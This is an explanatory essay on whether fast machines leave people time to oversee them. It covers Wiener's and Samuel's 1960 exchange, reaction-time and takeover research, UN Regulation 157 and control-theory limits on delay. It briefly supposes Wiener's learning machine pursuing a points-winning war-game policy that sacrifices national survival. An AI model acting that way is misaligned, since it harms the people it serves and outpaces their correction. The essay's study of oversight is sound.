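# Response latency in human-machine control, and whether minimising it reduces the scope for human oversight

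## What is the claim, and which delay is it about?

Response latency is the time between a person's request to a machine and the machine's response. Engineers mostly treat it as a defect and try to shorten it, so that a brake engages as soon as the driver presses the pedal and a screen changes as soon as someone touches it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some writers have worried about machines that are too quick. They argue that if a machine acts much faster than people can think, it may finish its work before anyone has judged whether the work was a good idea, and people then no longer control it in any useful sense. Others hold that people can stay in control only if the machine is quick, and in 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was already asking for computers that could keep up with a person's thinking. The two claims mostly don't contradict each other, because they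 mostly concern different delays.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener gave the worry its best-known early form. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He lectured on automation at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and the association's journal, *Science*, published an adapted version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

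His case against that assumption is scattered among remarks on checkers, slavery and fairy tales. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people.
2. People can perhaps understand any machine they build sooner or later, but "later" may fall long after the machine has finished its task.
3. Criticism of what the machine does can therefore arrive when it is no longer of any use.
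4. Human action depends on feedback. People steer by comparing what is happening with what they want, and without current information they cannot steer, however good the controls are.
5. So people can lose control of a machine that they have the power to switch off.

The argument depends mostly on feedback, which Wiener explained using the disease locomotor ataxia. A patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. Wiener thought this could be as great a deprivation as paralysis. The operator of a machine that processes incoming data faster than any person can is in a similar condition. The off switch works, but "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

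Wiener then turned to the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy in the fable who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-charm in his master's library, Wiener wrote, he might have drowned before he found it. This is a different kind of delay from the ataxic patient's. The boy can see the flood rising and knows he wants it to end, but he lacks the time to find the remedy.

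Wiener infers that people may not know when to stop a machine from the claim that they may not understand how it works, but this inference is weaker than it looks. To stop a machine in time, people need a sign that things are going wrong, and they can often read that sign without understanding the mechanism, as a driver who knows nothing about engines can still see a wall ahead. Understanding becomes necessary when a harmful step looks like a good one. Wiener imagined such a case, in which a learning machine trained on war games might follow a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival. Someone watching the machine would have to grasp the plan behind its moves before seeing any reason to interrupt it, and that could easily take longer than the moves themselves.

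### A warning with a condition attached

The article's most famous sentence warns people to check, before they start a machine, that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". Wiener was speaking of a machine with which people cannot efficiently interfere once they have started it, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete. The warning therefore does not cover fast actions that people can undo, or irreversible actions that unfold slowly and in plain view.

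A few years later, Wiener explained the other half of the conditional in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book with a preface dated 1963. He argued that people usually get what they want by checking intermediate results against their expectations, so "the feedback goes through us" and they can turn back. If designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal, the chances of catastrophe rise greatly, because the designers must foresee every step in advance instead of looking ahead a little way and thinking again when a difficulty comes up. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle with which he could take over before it hit a tree. He hardly mentions speed here, and a machine that worked for a month without anyone being able to inspect it would raise the same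 difficulty.

The 1960 article has an example of that kind, in which an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory needs to run at computer speed, and the owner could have shut it down on any day of those six months. Wiener seems to have meant the example as a real economic point as well as a fable, since he told an interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964) that automation made it very easy to build a factory that could produce more than its whole market could consume.

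Suppose the factory makes 100,000 more bottles a month than it sells. If the owner finds out after six months, he has 600,000 unsold bottles. If the surplus built up at half the rate, he would have 300,000. With a monthly sales report, he would have only 100,000, without slowing production or changing the machinery. The damage is the monthly surplus multiplied by the delay before somebody responds, and in this case the delay is much easier to reduce.

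Near the end of the article, Wiener wrote that humans and machines work on distinct time scales and do not mesh without serious difficulty. More generally, he said, similar problems arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. In his example the human is the faster one, because fifty years in the development of science are like a day in one person's life. A scientist therefore sees only a small part of the process he contributes to and can only partly check whether it serves the ends he cares about. Wiener offered this as an observation and did not support it with a model or measurements. If he was right, slowing a machine down helps only up to a point, because a process whose effects appear decades after the decision is also very hard to steer.

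### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Wiener had used checkers-playing programs as evidence that machines can surprise their makers, and Samuel had a personal stake because he had written the checkers program that Wiener would later cite by name. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he replied that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that wasn't put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to show, he wrote, are ones the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking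 Over Man's World".

This does not answer the point about speed, because each of the five steps above holds for a machine with no intentions. A car heading for a wall has no will, and the bottle factory does precisely what its owner programmed it to do. Samuel's position even lends Wiener some support. If every purpose in the machine was fixed beforehand, and nobody can correct it once it is running, the outcome depends on having chosen the purpose well.

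Samuel's reply does better against another argument in Wiener's article. Wiener wrote that learning machines could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and that they thereby escaped from his "completely effective control". This is an odd example for an argument about time. Although the programmer could no longer predict or beat the machine, he could have switched it off between any two moves, and he had many hours to think about what to do. Wiener also remarked, in an interview with U.S. News & World Report, that the checkers machine regularly defeated its inventor only until the inventor had learned a little more about checkers. Samuel has a real argument on whether a program's surprising moves show that it has purposes of its own.

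The two men were closer on that issue than the exchange suggests. Wiener had written in an earlier paper on automatic machinery that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, and that it merely embodied people's own stupidities and shortcomings. In draft comments on that paper sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) quoted the remark and called the conclusion still valid. But he still thought Wiener's later fears almost paranoid and largely unjustified, much as the abstract to Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had described artificial intelligence as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In the same drafts, Samuel listed the computer's million-fold speed advantage over the brain among its strengths, but did not discuss what it might mean for the person in charge of one.

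A defender of Samuel could argue that if a machine does only what its instructions specify, the programmer can include a stopping rule, so that no person has to react in time. The bottle factory could halt by itself whenever the warehouse is full. This is a good answer for dangers that someone has foreseen. Wiener agreed that such "failsafe" devices are legitimate and useful against a particular danger that people understand, but thought them of very little value against one that nobody has recognised yet. For unrecognised dangers, someone still has to notice that something is wrong while the machine is running.

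### The delays that "latency" covers

Wiener's examples involve several delays, and "latency" can refer to most of them. The table lists them separately and shows what each would be in a car.

| Term | Meaning | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Interface latency | The time between a person's command or question and the machine's visible reply | From the press of the brake pedal until the car begins to slow |
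| Machine loop time | The time a machine takes to sense, decide and act on its own | From the moment an obstacle comes within range of an automatic braking system until that system applies the brakes |
| Transmission delay | The time a signal spends travelling between the person and the machine | The radio delay between a remote driver and the vehicle |
| Intervention time | The time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time until the action takes effect | From the moment the wall comes into view until the brakes grip |
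| Time available | The time from the first usable sign of trouble to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer | From the moment the wall comes into view until the last point at which braking would still stop the car short of it |
| Hold | A deliberate delay between a machine's decision and its execution | A self-driving car signals a lane change and waits two seconds before it moves |

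These quantities can change independently, and they affect a person's control in different ways. Interface latency and transmission delay both add to intervention time, because the person waits for the machine to show what is happening and then waits again for the command to take effect. Shortening either delay helps the person. Shortening machine loop time reduces the time available if the machine also reaches the point of no return sooner, but it does not change what the person has to do. A hold adds to the time available, provided that someone can see the decision during the pause and cancel it.

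Action rate, the number of actions a system takes per unit of time, is easy to confuse with speed. A thousand machines that each need an hour per decision make about 17 decisions a minute between them, although no single decision is quick. The number of actions that go through before a person can stop the process is the action rate multiplied by the intervention time. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to see a problem and halt this system, about 170 decisions will go through first. This may be tolerable if each decision is small and reversible, but small errors can add up, as they did at the bottle factory that went out of business.

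### Oversight and the loop

Oversight here means a person's informed ability to change or stop what a machine does, before, during or after the act. Someone who can reach the switch but doesn't know when to use it does not have oversight. Like Wiener's ataxic patient, they can act but lack the information to act well. People can oversee a process that is too fast to interrupt if they can set its limits beforehand or reverse its results later.

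Writers on automation often describe oversight by a person's position relative to a "loop", the machine's repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop watches and can veto, and a person out of the loop does neither. Usage is looser than these definitions. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a legal article on military AI, "in the loop" generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement, "on the loop" means human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and "off" or "out of" the loop means that humans are absent. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, is stricter and reserves "in the loop" for robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.

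Time matters differently in each position. When the machine must wait for approval, it cannot act before the person decides, but the chance to act may pass while the person thinks, and someone under pressure may approve without understanding. When the machine goes ahead unless someone objects, oversight depends on whether the person can object in time. When the person is out of the loop, people can exercise control only through choices made before the machine starts and repairs made afterwards.

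Someone with a minute to veto and someone with a tenth of a second are both "on the loop", so the label alone is not very informative. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* makes a similar complaint that the speed at which information arrives and the urgency of the decisions will often make appropriate intervention impossible. The essay groups network lag, slow human cognition and missing information under "network delays", but they are better kept separate because a faster connection fixes only the lag.

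Legal scholars have objected to the labels on broader grounds. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, criticises the usual definition of the phrase as misleading and proposes that policymakers regulate the whole system of human and machine instead of carelessly placing a person somewhere inside it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sorts the ways such arrangements fail and finds that many are outside the person's control. The law then risks making that person a scapegoat. A clear example is a person who has a veto but too little time to use it.

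### The basic condition

For a person to prevent a harm while a machine is running, one inequality must hold:

intervention time < time available

The machine's speed matters only when it changes one of the two quantities in the inequality. In the bottle factory the inequality fails even though the machine is slow, and this could happen in two ways. If unsold stock was visibly piling up in the warehouse, the owner had months to act but didn't notice, so his intervention time was too long. A more attentive owner would have solved that problem. If none of the figures that reached him hinted at the glut, he had no usable sign until the money was gone, so the time available was close to nothing. In that case he needed better reporting.

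Wiener's other example is a car, and here the quantities are easy to calculate. By the time a driver can react to what his senses tell him and stop, he wrote, the car may already have run head on into a wall. Suppose that the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), that the wall comes into view 50 metres ahead, and that the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

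20² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 28.6 metres

This leaves 50 − 28.6 = 21.4 metres that the car can cover before the brakes must grip. At 20 metres per second, that takes about 1.07 seconds. In that time the driver has to see the wall, understand that the car will hit it, decide to brake and move a foot, and the brakes have to respond. Whether an ordinary driver can do this depends on human reaction times, which researchers have measured in some detail.

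For a distance *d*, a speed *v* and a deceleration *a*, the general formula is

time available = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

A higher speed leaves the driver less time because the car reaches the wall sooner and needs more room to stop. At 15 metres per second he has about 2.26 seconds before he must brake. At 25 metres per second, a quarter faster than in the original example, he has 0.21 seconds, four fifths less than in that example. Above roughly 26.5 metres per second the braking distance is longer than 50 metres, so no driver or automatic system could stop the car in time, however quick its reactions.

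The driver can gain time without slowing down. If he sees the wall from 100 metres instead of 50, he has 3.57 seconds at the original speed, more than three times as long. He loses time if the brakes grip half a second after he presses the pedal. This interface latency counts towards his intervention time and leaves him 0.57 seconds of the original 1.07 to see, decide and move. Brakes that respond at once would restore the half second, but driving at about 22.8 metres per second instead of 20 would use it up again.

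## How long does a person need to step in?

The driver heading for the wall had about a second to notice it, understand the danger, decide to brake and move his foot. Psychologists have timed noticing and moving to the millisecond. They know less about how long understanding takes, although it is often the longest stage.

### Reacting to a signal

Simple reaction time is the time a person takes to make one known response to one known signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured it in 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted monitor and mouse delays. Detecting the bull's eye took about 131 milliseconds, and pressing the button took most of the rest. Reactions slowed by only about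 half a millisecond per year of age.

The people tested had nothing else to do. They knew what would appear, had a finger ready, and saw a new bull's eye every second or two. Few supervisors work in such easy conditions, so 0.2 seconds is a minimum for them, not a typical response time.

Choosing among several responses takes longer. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up, and he found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, measuring the choices in bits, and psychologists now call the result the Hick-Hyman law. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the version in recent use, written here with logarithms to base 2:

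*T* = *T*₀ + *a* log₂ *N*

*N* is the number of equally likely options, and *a* is the time that each doubling of *N* adds. *T*₀ is the time taken by everything that doesn't depend on *N*, such as seeing the signal and moving a finger.

With a single option the logarithm is zero, so *T*₀ should be close to the simple reaction time of 0.21 seconds. For *a*, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so each doubling adds about 0.2 seconds. The formula then gives:

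- 2 options: 0.21 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.41 seconds
- 4 options: 0.21 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.61 seconds
- 8 options: 0.21 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.81 seconds

The four-option figure is about right. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* cites two large studies with four options, with average response times of 0.556 and 0.728 seconds. The slower group was about eight years older, but the age difference explains little of the gap. Differences in computer equipment can change such measurements by more than a tenth of a second.

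An operator with a panel of eight buttons therefore loses some time, but doubling the panel to sixteen would add only another 0.2 seconds. Hyman also varied how likely each signal was, and people took longer to respond to the rarer ones, which carry more information. This would slow responses to alarms, which are rare on a reliable machine. Practice helps a great deal, though. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people reacted equally fast however many options they had. Operators can practise responding to a familiar alarm, but not to a danger that nobody has foreseen.

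People respond late to a signal that arrives while they are still dealing with an earlier one. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and they usually explain it as a bottleneck in which people can perceive two signals at once but choose only one response at a time. Suppose an operator is busy choosing a response to one alarm until 0.4 seconds after it sounds. A second alarm sounds at 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.1 seconds to perceive. The operator could start choosing a response to it at 0.2 seconds but is busy until 0.4, so the second response comes 0.2 seconds late. If the second alarm had sounded at 0.3 seconds, there would have been no delay.

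Even a habit as well practised as braking is subject to this delay. In *Central Interference in Driving* (Levy, Pashler and Boer, 2006), people in a simulator braked more slowly in response to the brake lights of the car in front if they had just had to respond to something else. A fraction of a second matters little to someone with minutes to spare, but one fault in a complex machine can set off a string of alarms, and each has to wait until the operator has dealt with the ones before it.

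### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimated that people process about 10 bits per second in almost anything they do. For example, a fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits per second. In another example, a champion inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 11.8 bits per second. The senses gather around a billion bits per second, but nearly all of that information has no effect on what the person does.

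Their table of activities ranges from about 5 bits per second for choice reactions to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a lower capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the selection of what reaches conscious attention. They varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and calculated the capacity from the errors people made.

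Several objections concern what the estimate measures. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly argues that the estimate for the Rubik's cube counts the decision to turn a face but leaves out the grip, the muscle coordination and the corrections by touch. Jiang also leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that never shows in their behaviour.

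*Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes an older objection to the Hick-Hyman law itself, from the psychologist Donald Laming. Engineers derive a communication channel's capacity by assuming that the sender can encode long runs of symbols together. People in a choice experiment get one signal at a time, so their reaction times can't measure capacity in that sense. The formula still describes how long people take, but the objection weakens the case for treating 5 bits per second as a measure of the brain's capacity. The calculation for the typist doesn't depend on that interpretation.

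The estimate of 10 bits per second is easy to misuse in discussing oversight because it measures a rate, not a delay. A veto is a choice between "stop" and "go on", which is at most one bit. At 10 bits per second it should take a tenth of a second, yet people need twice that just to press a button when a bull's eye appears. The rate matters when someone has to absorb information before deciding. Zheng and Meister put ordinary reading at 28 to 45 characters per second, so a 300-character warning takes between 7 and 11 seconds to read. The driver in front of the wall would have to brake in a fraction of that time.

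### From seeing to understanding

In her 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, gave the standard account of how people understand a situation. She divided situation awareness into three levels. People first perceive the relevant things around them, then comprehend what they mean for their goals, and then project what will happen next. A driver might see brake lights ahead and a van in the mirror, comprehend that the lane is blocked and the next one is occupied, and project that the van will have passed in two seconds, leaving room to pull out behind it.

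A person can react to a single signal with a prepared response, but needs several pieces of information to understand a situation. People collect these mostly one at a time, because they can look in only one place and, as Zheng and Meister emphasise, seem to think about only one thing at once. If a driver needs eight quarter-second glances at the road, mirrors and instruments, looking alone takes two seconds. Some information takes longer than a glance to collect. A driver can see where a van is in one glance, but has to watch it for a while to judge its speed, which he needs to predict where it will be.

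In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long people need to take in a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and say how fast each was moving. Placement improved with clip length up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. These times are probably longer than many real decisions require, because participants had to reconstruct the whole scene and a driver may need only the part directly ahead. Even so, they are dozens of times longer than a simple reaction takes.

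### Taking back the wheel

Much of the evidence on how long these stages take in total comes from automated cars. In a car with "Level 3" automation, the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The person may do something else during that time but must take over when the car requests it. Researchers usually define takeover time as the interval from that request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, sets the end point at the driver's first conscious input.

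*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment, run at Delft University of Technology. Participants did a memory task while a simulated car drove itself at 100 kilometres an hour. After 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, the simulator issued a takeover request, 7 seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead. Each participant went through this nine times. Other researchers have used lead times of 5 to 8 seconds, and *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* notes considerable debate about how much time drivers need.

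In the main meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or a vibration instead of only a light. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were also quicker if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so a study with nine takeovers within a minute of one another probably underestimates how long a commuter who has not touched the wheel for three weeks would take.

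*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average takeover time of about 2.72 seconds from earlier research. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 76 metres in that time. The paper calls this the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely, but many drivers need longer than the average. In its own road tests, two cars that reached the limits of their automated steering issued takeover requests an average of only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Drivers who relied on those warnings would have needed to take over about five times faster than average.

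Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals can be much slower than the mean, and that collisions are the outliers. The meta-analysis found that the spread of takeover times rises with the mean, so whatever slows the typical driver also makes the slowest ones harder to predict. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied 26 drivers in a simulator with no emergency or deadline. The median time was roughly four and a half seconds, or about six if the driver had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. If one takeover in a thousand takes longer than the time available, a fleet with 50,000 takeovers a day will average 50 failures a day.

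All these times measure when the driver starts to control the car, and that may be well before the driver understands the traffic. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, participants had 8 seconds to respond while reading a text, and they could regain control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or just pushing a button. A person can push a button without looking up. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* uses a stricter measure that adds three intervals: the time until the driver's first response, the time until the driver works the steering or brakes, and the time until the car is stable again. It then compares their sum with

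time available = (distance to the hazard − minimum safe distance) ÷ speed

A driver travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a hazard 200 metres ahead has 6.1 seconds before reaching the safe distance of 30 metres. An average driver would take about 2.7 seconds to first touch the controls, leaving about 3.4 seconds for the rest of the response.

The speed and quality of a takeover seem to have partly different causes. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used simulator data to predict drivers' performance. Better situation awareness went with faster responses, especially reflexive ones, while spare mental capacity mattered more overall for the quality of the driving that followed. These statistical predictions don't establish causes, but they fit the idea that a busy driver can grab the wheel promptly and then steer badly. Warnings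 can partly allow for this. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites work in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the international rules for automated lane-keeping systems, effectively gives the driver 10 seconds to step in. After the system asks the driver to take over, it keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to stop the car, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. If there is a severe fault, it can start the manoeuvre at once.

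Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time and longer than the lead times in most of the experiments above, but it would not have been enough for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study. Lu and colleagues' participants needed about that long to learn where the other cars were, and longer to judge speeds as well as they eventually could. Ten seconds therefore gives most drivers time to take control of the car and some of them time to understand the traffic.

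The regulation's main strength is that the car stops by itself if the driver fails to take over. Safety therefore depends less on every driver being fast enough, although stopping in a live traffic lane has its own dangers. The protection is weaker for drivers who respond too quickly. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds, before checking the mirrors, gives up the remaining eight seconds allowed for taking over.

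### What watching does to the watcher

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. People who supervise reliable machines may watch for hours or years with nothing to do, and the waiting makes them slower to intervene. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer." They are writing about AI agents, whose users tire of approving one action after another, but they trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less fit its operator becomes to take over when it fails.

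A person has to notice a problem before stepping in, and attention can fade over a long watch. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint echoes towards the end of their watches. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, even though they had nothing else to look at and only one thing to detect. Someone who misses a signal can't begin to intervene until something else reveals the problem.

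A second machine could monitor the system and raise an alarm, but people may come to trust the alarm too much. ILANZ's *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), a set of conference slides, separates complacency, in which operators assume the system is infallible and stop monitoring it, from automation bias, in which they trust it over other information, including their own senses. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event more often than students without one. Those with the aid also followed some of its wrong recommendations, although their instruments were always right and contradicted it. Missing an event delays intervention until someone looks, and following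 a wrong recommendation can prevent intervention altogether.

Some skills fade more than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising when an instrument had failed. For a supervisor, this is worse than losing manual skill, because thinking already takes longer than moving. A regulator who checks only whether operators can still handle the controls may also miss most of the decline.

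### Planning or scrambling

So far, intervention time has looked like something a person needs and the machine either allows or doesn't. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who worked on industrial accidents, thought that the time people believe they have also changes how they decide. His contextual control model, which he set out in *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control* (1993), describes four ways of acting:

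- In strategic control, people look well ahead and weigh their wider goals.
- In tactical control, they follow a known plan or procedure.
- In opportunistic control, they respond to whatever stands out at the moment.
- In scrambled control, their choice of action is close to random, as in panic.

People move down this list when they feel short of time and can move back up when they feel they have more. Familiarity and whether the last action worked also matter. Someone who scrambles is likely to choose badly, which can create new problems that leave even less time for thought.

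The time a supervisor thinks he has matters as well as the time he actually has, and misjudging it in either direction is harmful. A supervisor who has a minute but thinks he has five seconds may press the first button within reach, while one who thinks he has a minute but has only five seconds may still be planning his response when the plant explodes.

In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with 5 seconds' warning decided sooner than drivers with 7 seconds, but generally drove worse afterwards. The meta-analysis also found faster takeovers in more urgent situations. The short times in urgent experiments may therefore partly reflect people rushing, and a designer who assumes people need only that much time, and allows them no more, will get more rushed takeovers.

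Hollnagel's model gives no times, in seconds, at which one of these modes changes into another, so it is hard to test and of limited use for setting a deadline. The times presumably depend on the person and the task. An experienced operator with ten seconds to act might calmly follow a procedure, while a beginner with the same ten seconds might panic.

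## What does control theory say about a slow supervisor?

The driver heading for the wall has to intervene only once, but many supervisors have to keep correcting a process for hours to hold it on course. If each correction responds to an old reading, the corrections themselves can push the process off course. Control theory, the engineering and mathematics of steering by feedback, gives exact limits on how slow such a supervisor can be, at least for simple processes.

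### How late corrections go wrong

Someone adjusting a shower steers by feedback, as Wiener said people do, but the water takes ten seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. He feels cold water, turns the tap towards hot, notices no difference and turns it further. When the hot water arrives it scalds him, so he turns the tap back, again too far. He overshoots because he responds, sensibly, to the water he can feel but ignores the water already in the pipe. If he turned the tap a little at a time and waited after each turn, he would eventually get a comfortable shower.

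Waiting works because the shower doesn't get any worse in the meantime, but some processes do. Suppose a chemical reactor should stay at 80 degrees. If it gets slightly too hot, the reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, which makes the reactor hotter still. If it gets slightly too cold, the reaction slows and the reactor cools further. Engineers call such a process unstable. A slow operator has to correct it gently enough to avoid overshooting but strongly enough to outpace the growth of the error, which becomes impossible once the delay is long enough.

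### The longest workable delay

Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the reactor is too hot, or a negative number if it is too cold. Without any correction, *x* grows in proportion to its own size:

*x*′ = *ax*

Here *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes and *a* is the growth rate. The operator adds cooling in proportion to the error, but the cooling that takes effect now responds to the temperature at an earlier time:

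*x*′(*t*) = *ax*(*t*) − *kx*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *k* is the strength of the correction, and *τ* is the operator's intervention time, the total delay between a change in temperature and the effect of the operator's response.

With no delay, the equation becomes *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*, and the error shrinks whenever *k* is greater than *a*. With a longer delay, the temperature swings above and below 80 degrees before it settles. At some critical delay the swings stop dying away and stay the same size for ever, so that *x* = cos *ωt*, where *ω* measures how fast the temperature swings. Putting this into the equation and matching the two sides gives:

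*k* cos *ωτ* = *a*

*k* sin *ωτ* = *ω*

Dividing the second line by the first gives tan *ωτ* = *ω*/*a*, or

*aτ* = *ωτ* ÷ tan *ωτ*

At the shortest delay that satisfies these equations, *ωτ* is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, measured in radians. The tangent of such an angle is always larger than the angle itself, so the right-hand side is less than 1. However strong the correction, then, the swings stop dying away before *aτ* reaches 1. Proportional correction can stabilise the reactor only if

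*aτ* < 1

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, worked through this equation as an example in a paper on more complicated processes, such as spreading heat. They gave the critical delay for each strength of correction:

critical delay = arccos(*a*/*k*) ÷ √(*k*² − *a*²)

They also showed that the process stays unstable at every longer delay. *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing* (Stepan, 2009) traces early stability analyses of equations of this kind to the 1940s. But according to Kunisch and Rodrigues, the literature had not explicitly stated that there is a delay beyond which no strength of correction works.

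The condition is easier to use in terms of the doubling time, which is the time an uncorrected error takes to double. It equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by *a*. The total delay must therefore be less than 1 ÷ 0.693, or about 1.44, doubling times. If the reactor's error doubles every minute, the limit is about 87 seconds.

An operator can get close to 87 seconds only by correcting very gently. The formula gives these limits for the same reactor:

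| Strength of correction, as a multiple of the growth rate | Longest workable delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 81 seconds |
| 1.5 | 65 seconds |
| 2 | 52 seconds |
| 5 | 24 seconds |

An operator with a delay of 60 seconds could stabilise the reactor with a correction 1.5 times the growth rate, but a correction twice the growth rate would cause ever-larger swings. A slow supervisor who responds to a growing problem by correcting harder can therefore make it worse. Very gentle correction is also risky, because it leaves little room for error in the operator's estimate of the process. If the operator sets the correction at 1.1 times the expected growth rate and the reaction turns out to be 15 per cent more vigorous than expected, the correction is too weak and the temperature runs away.

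The bottle factory is much easier to control. Unsold stock builds up steadily, but the existing stock doesn't produce more stock, so *a* is zero. The same equations then allow any delay, as long as *kτ* is less than about 1.57. An owner whose sales figures are six months old can still bring the stock back to its target if he plans each month to remove no more than about a quarter of the excess shown in those figures, though this may take too long to prevent bankruptcy.

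The condition does not depend on how fast the machine works. A person who responds within a few hours could steer a machine that makes a million adjustments a second, if its errors double only once a day. If a machine acts once a minute but its errors double every ten seconds, its supervisor would have about 14 seconds to respond.

The equation assumes one fixed delay, but real delays vary. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) found that if a loop of this kind is stable with a fixed delay, it is also stable when the delay is spread out around the same average. With a spread-out delay, old and new readings act together at every moment, so the result fits a team whose members respond at different speeds better than one operator who is occasionally very slow.

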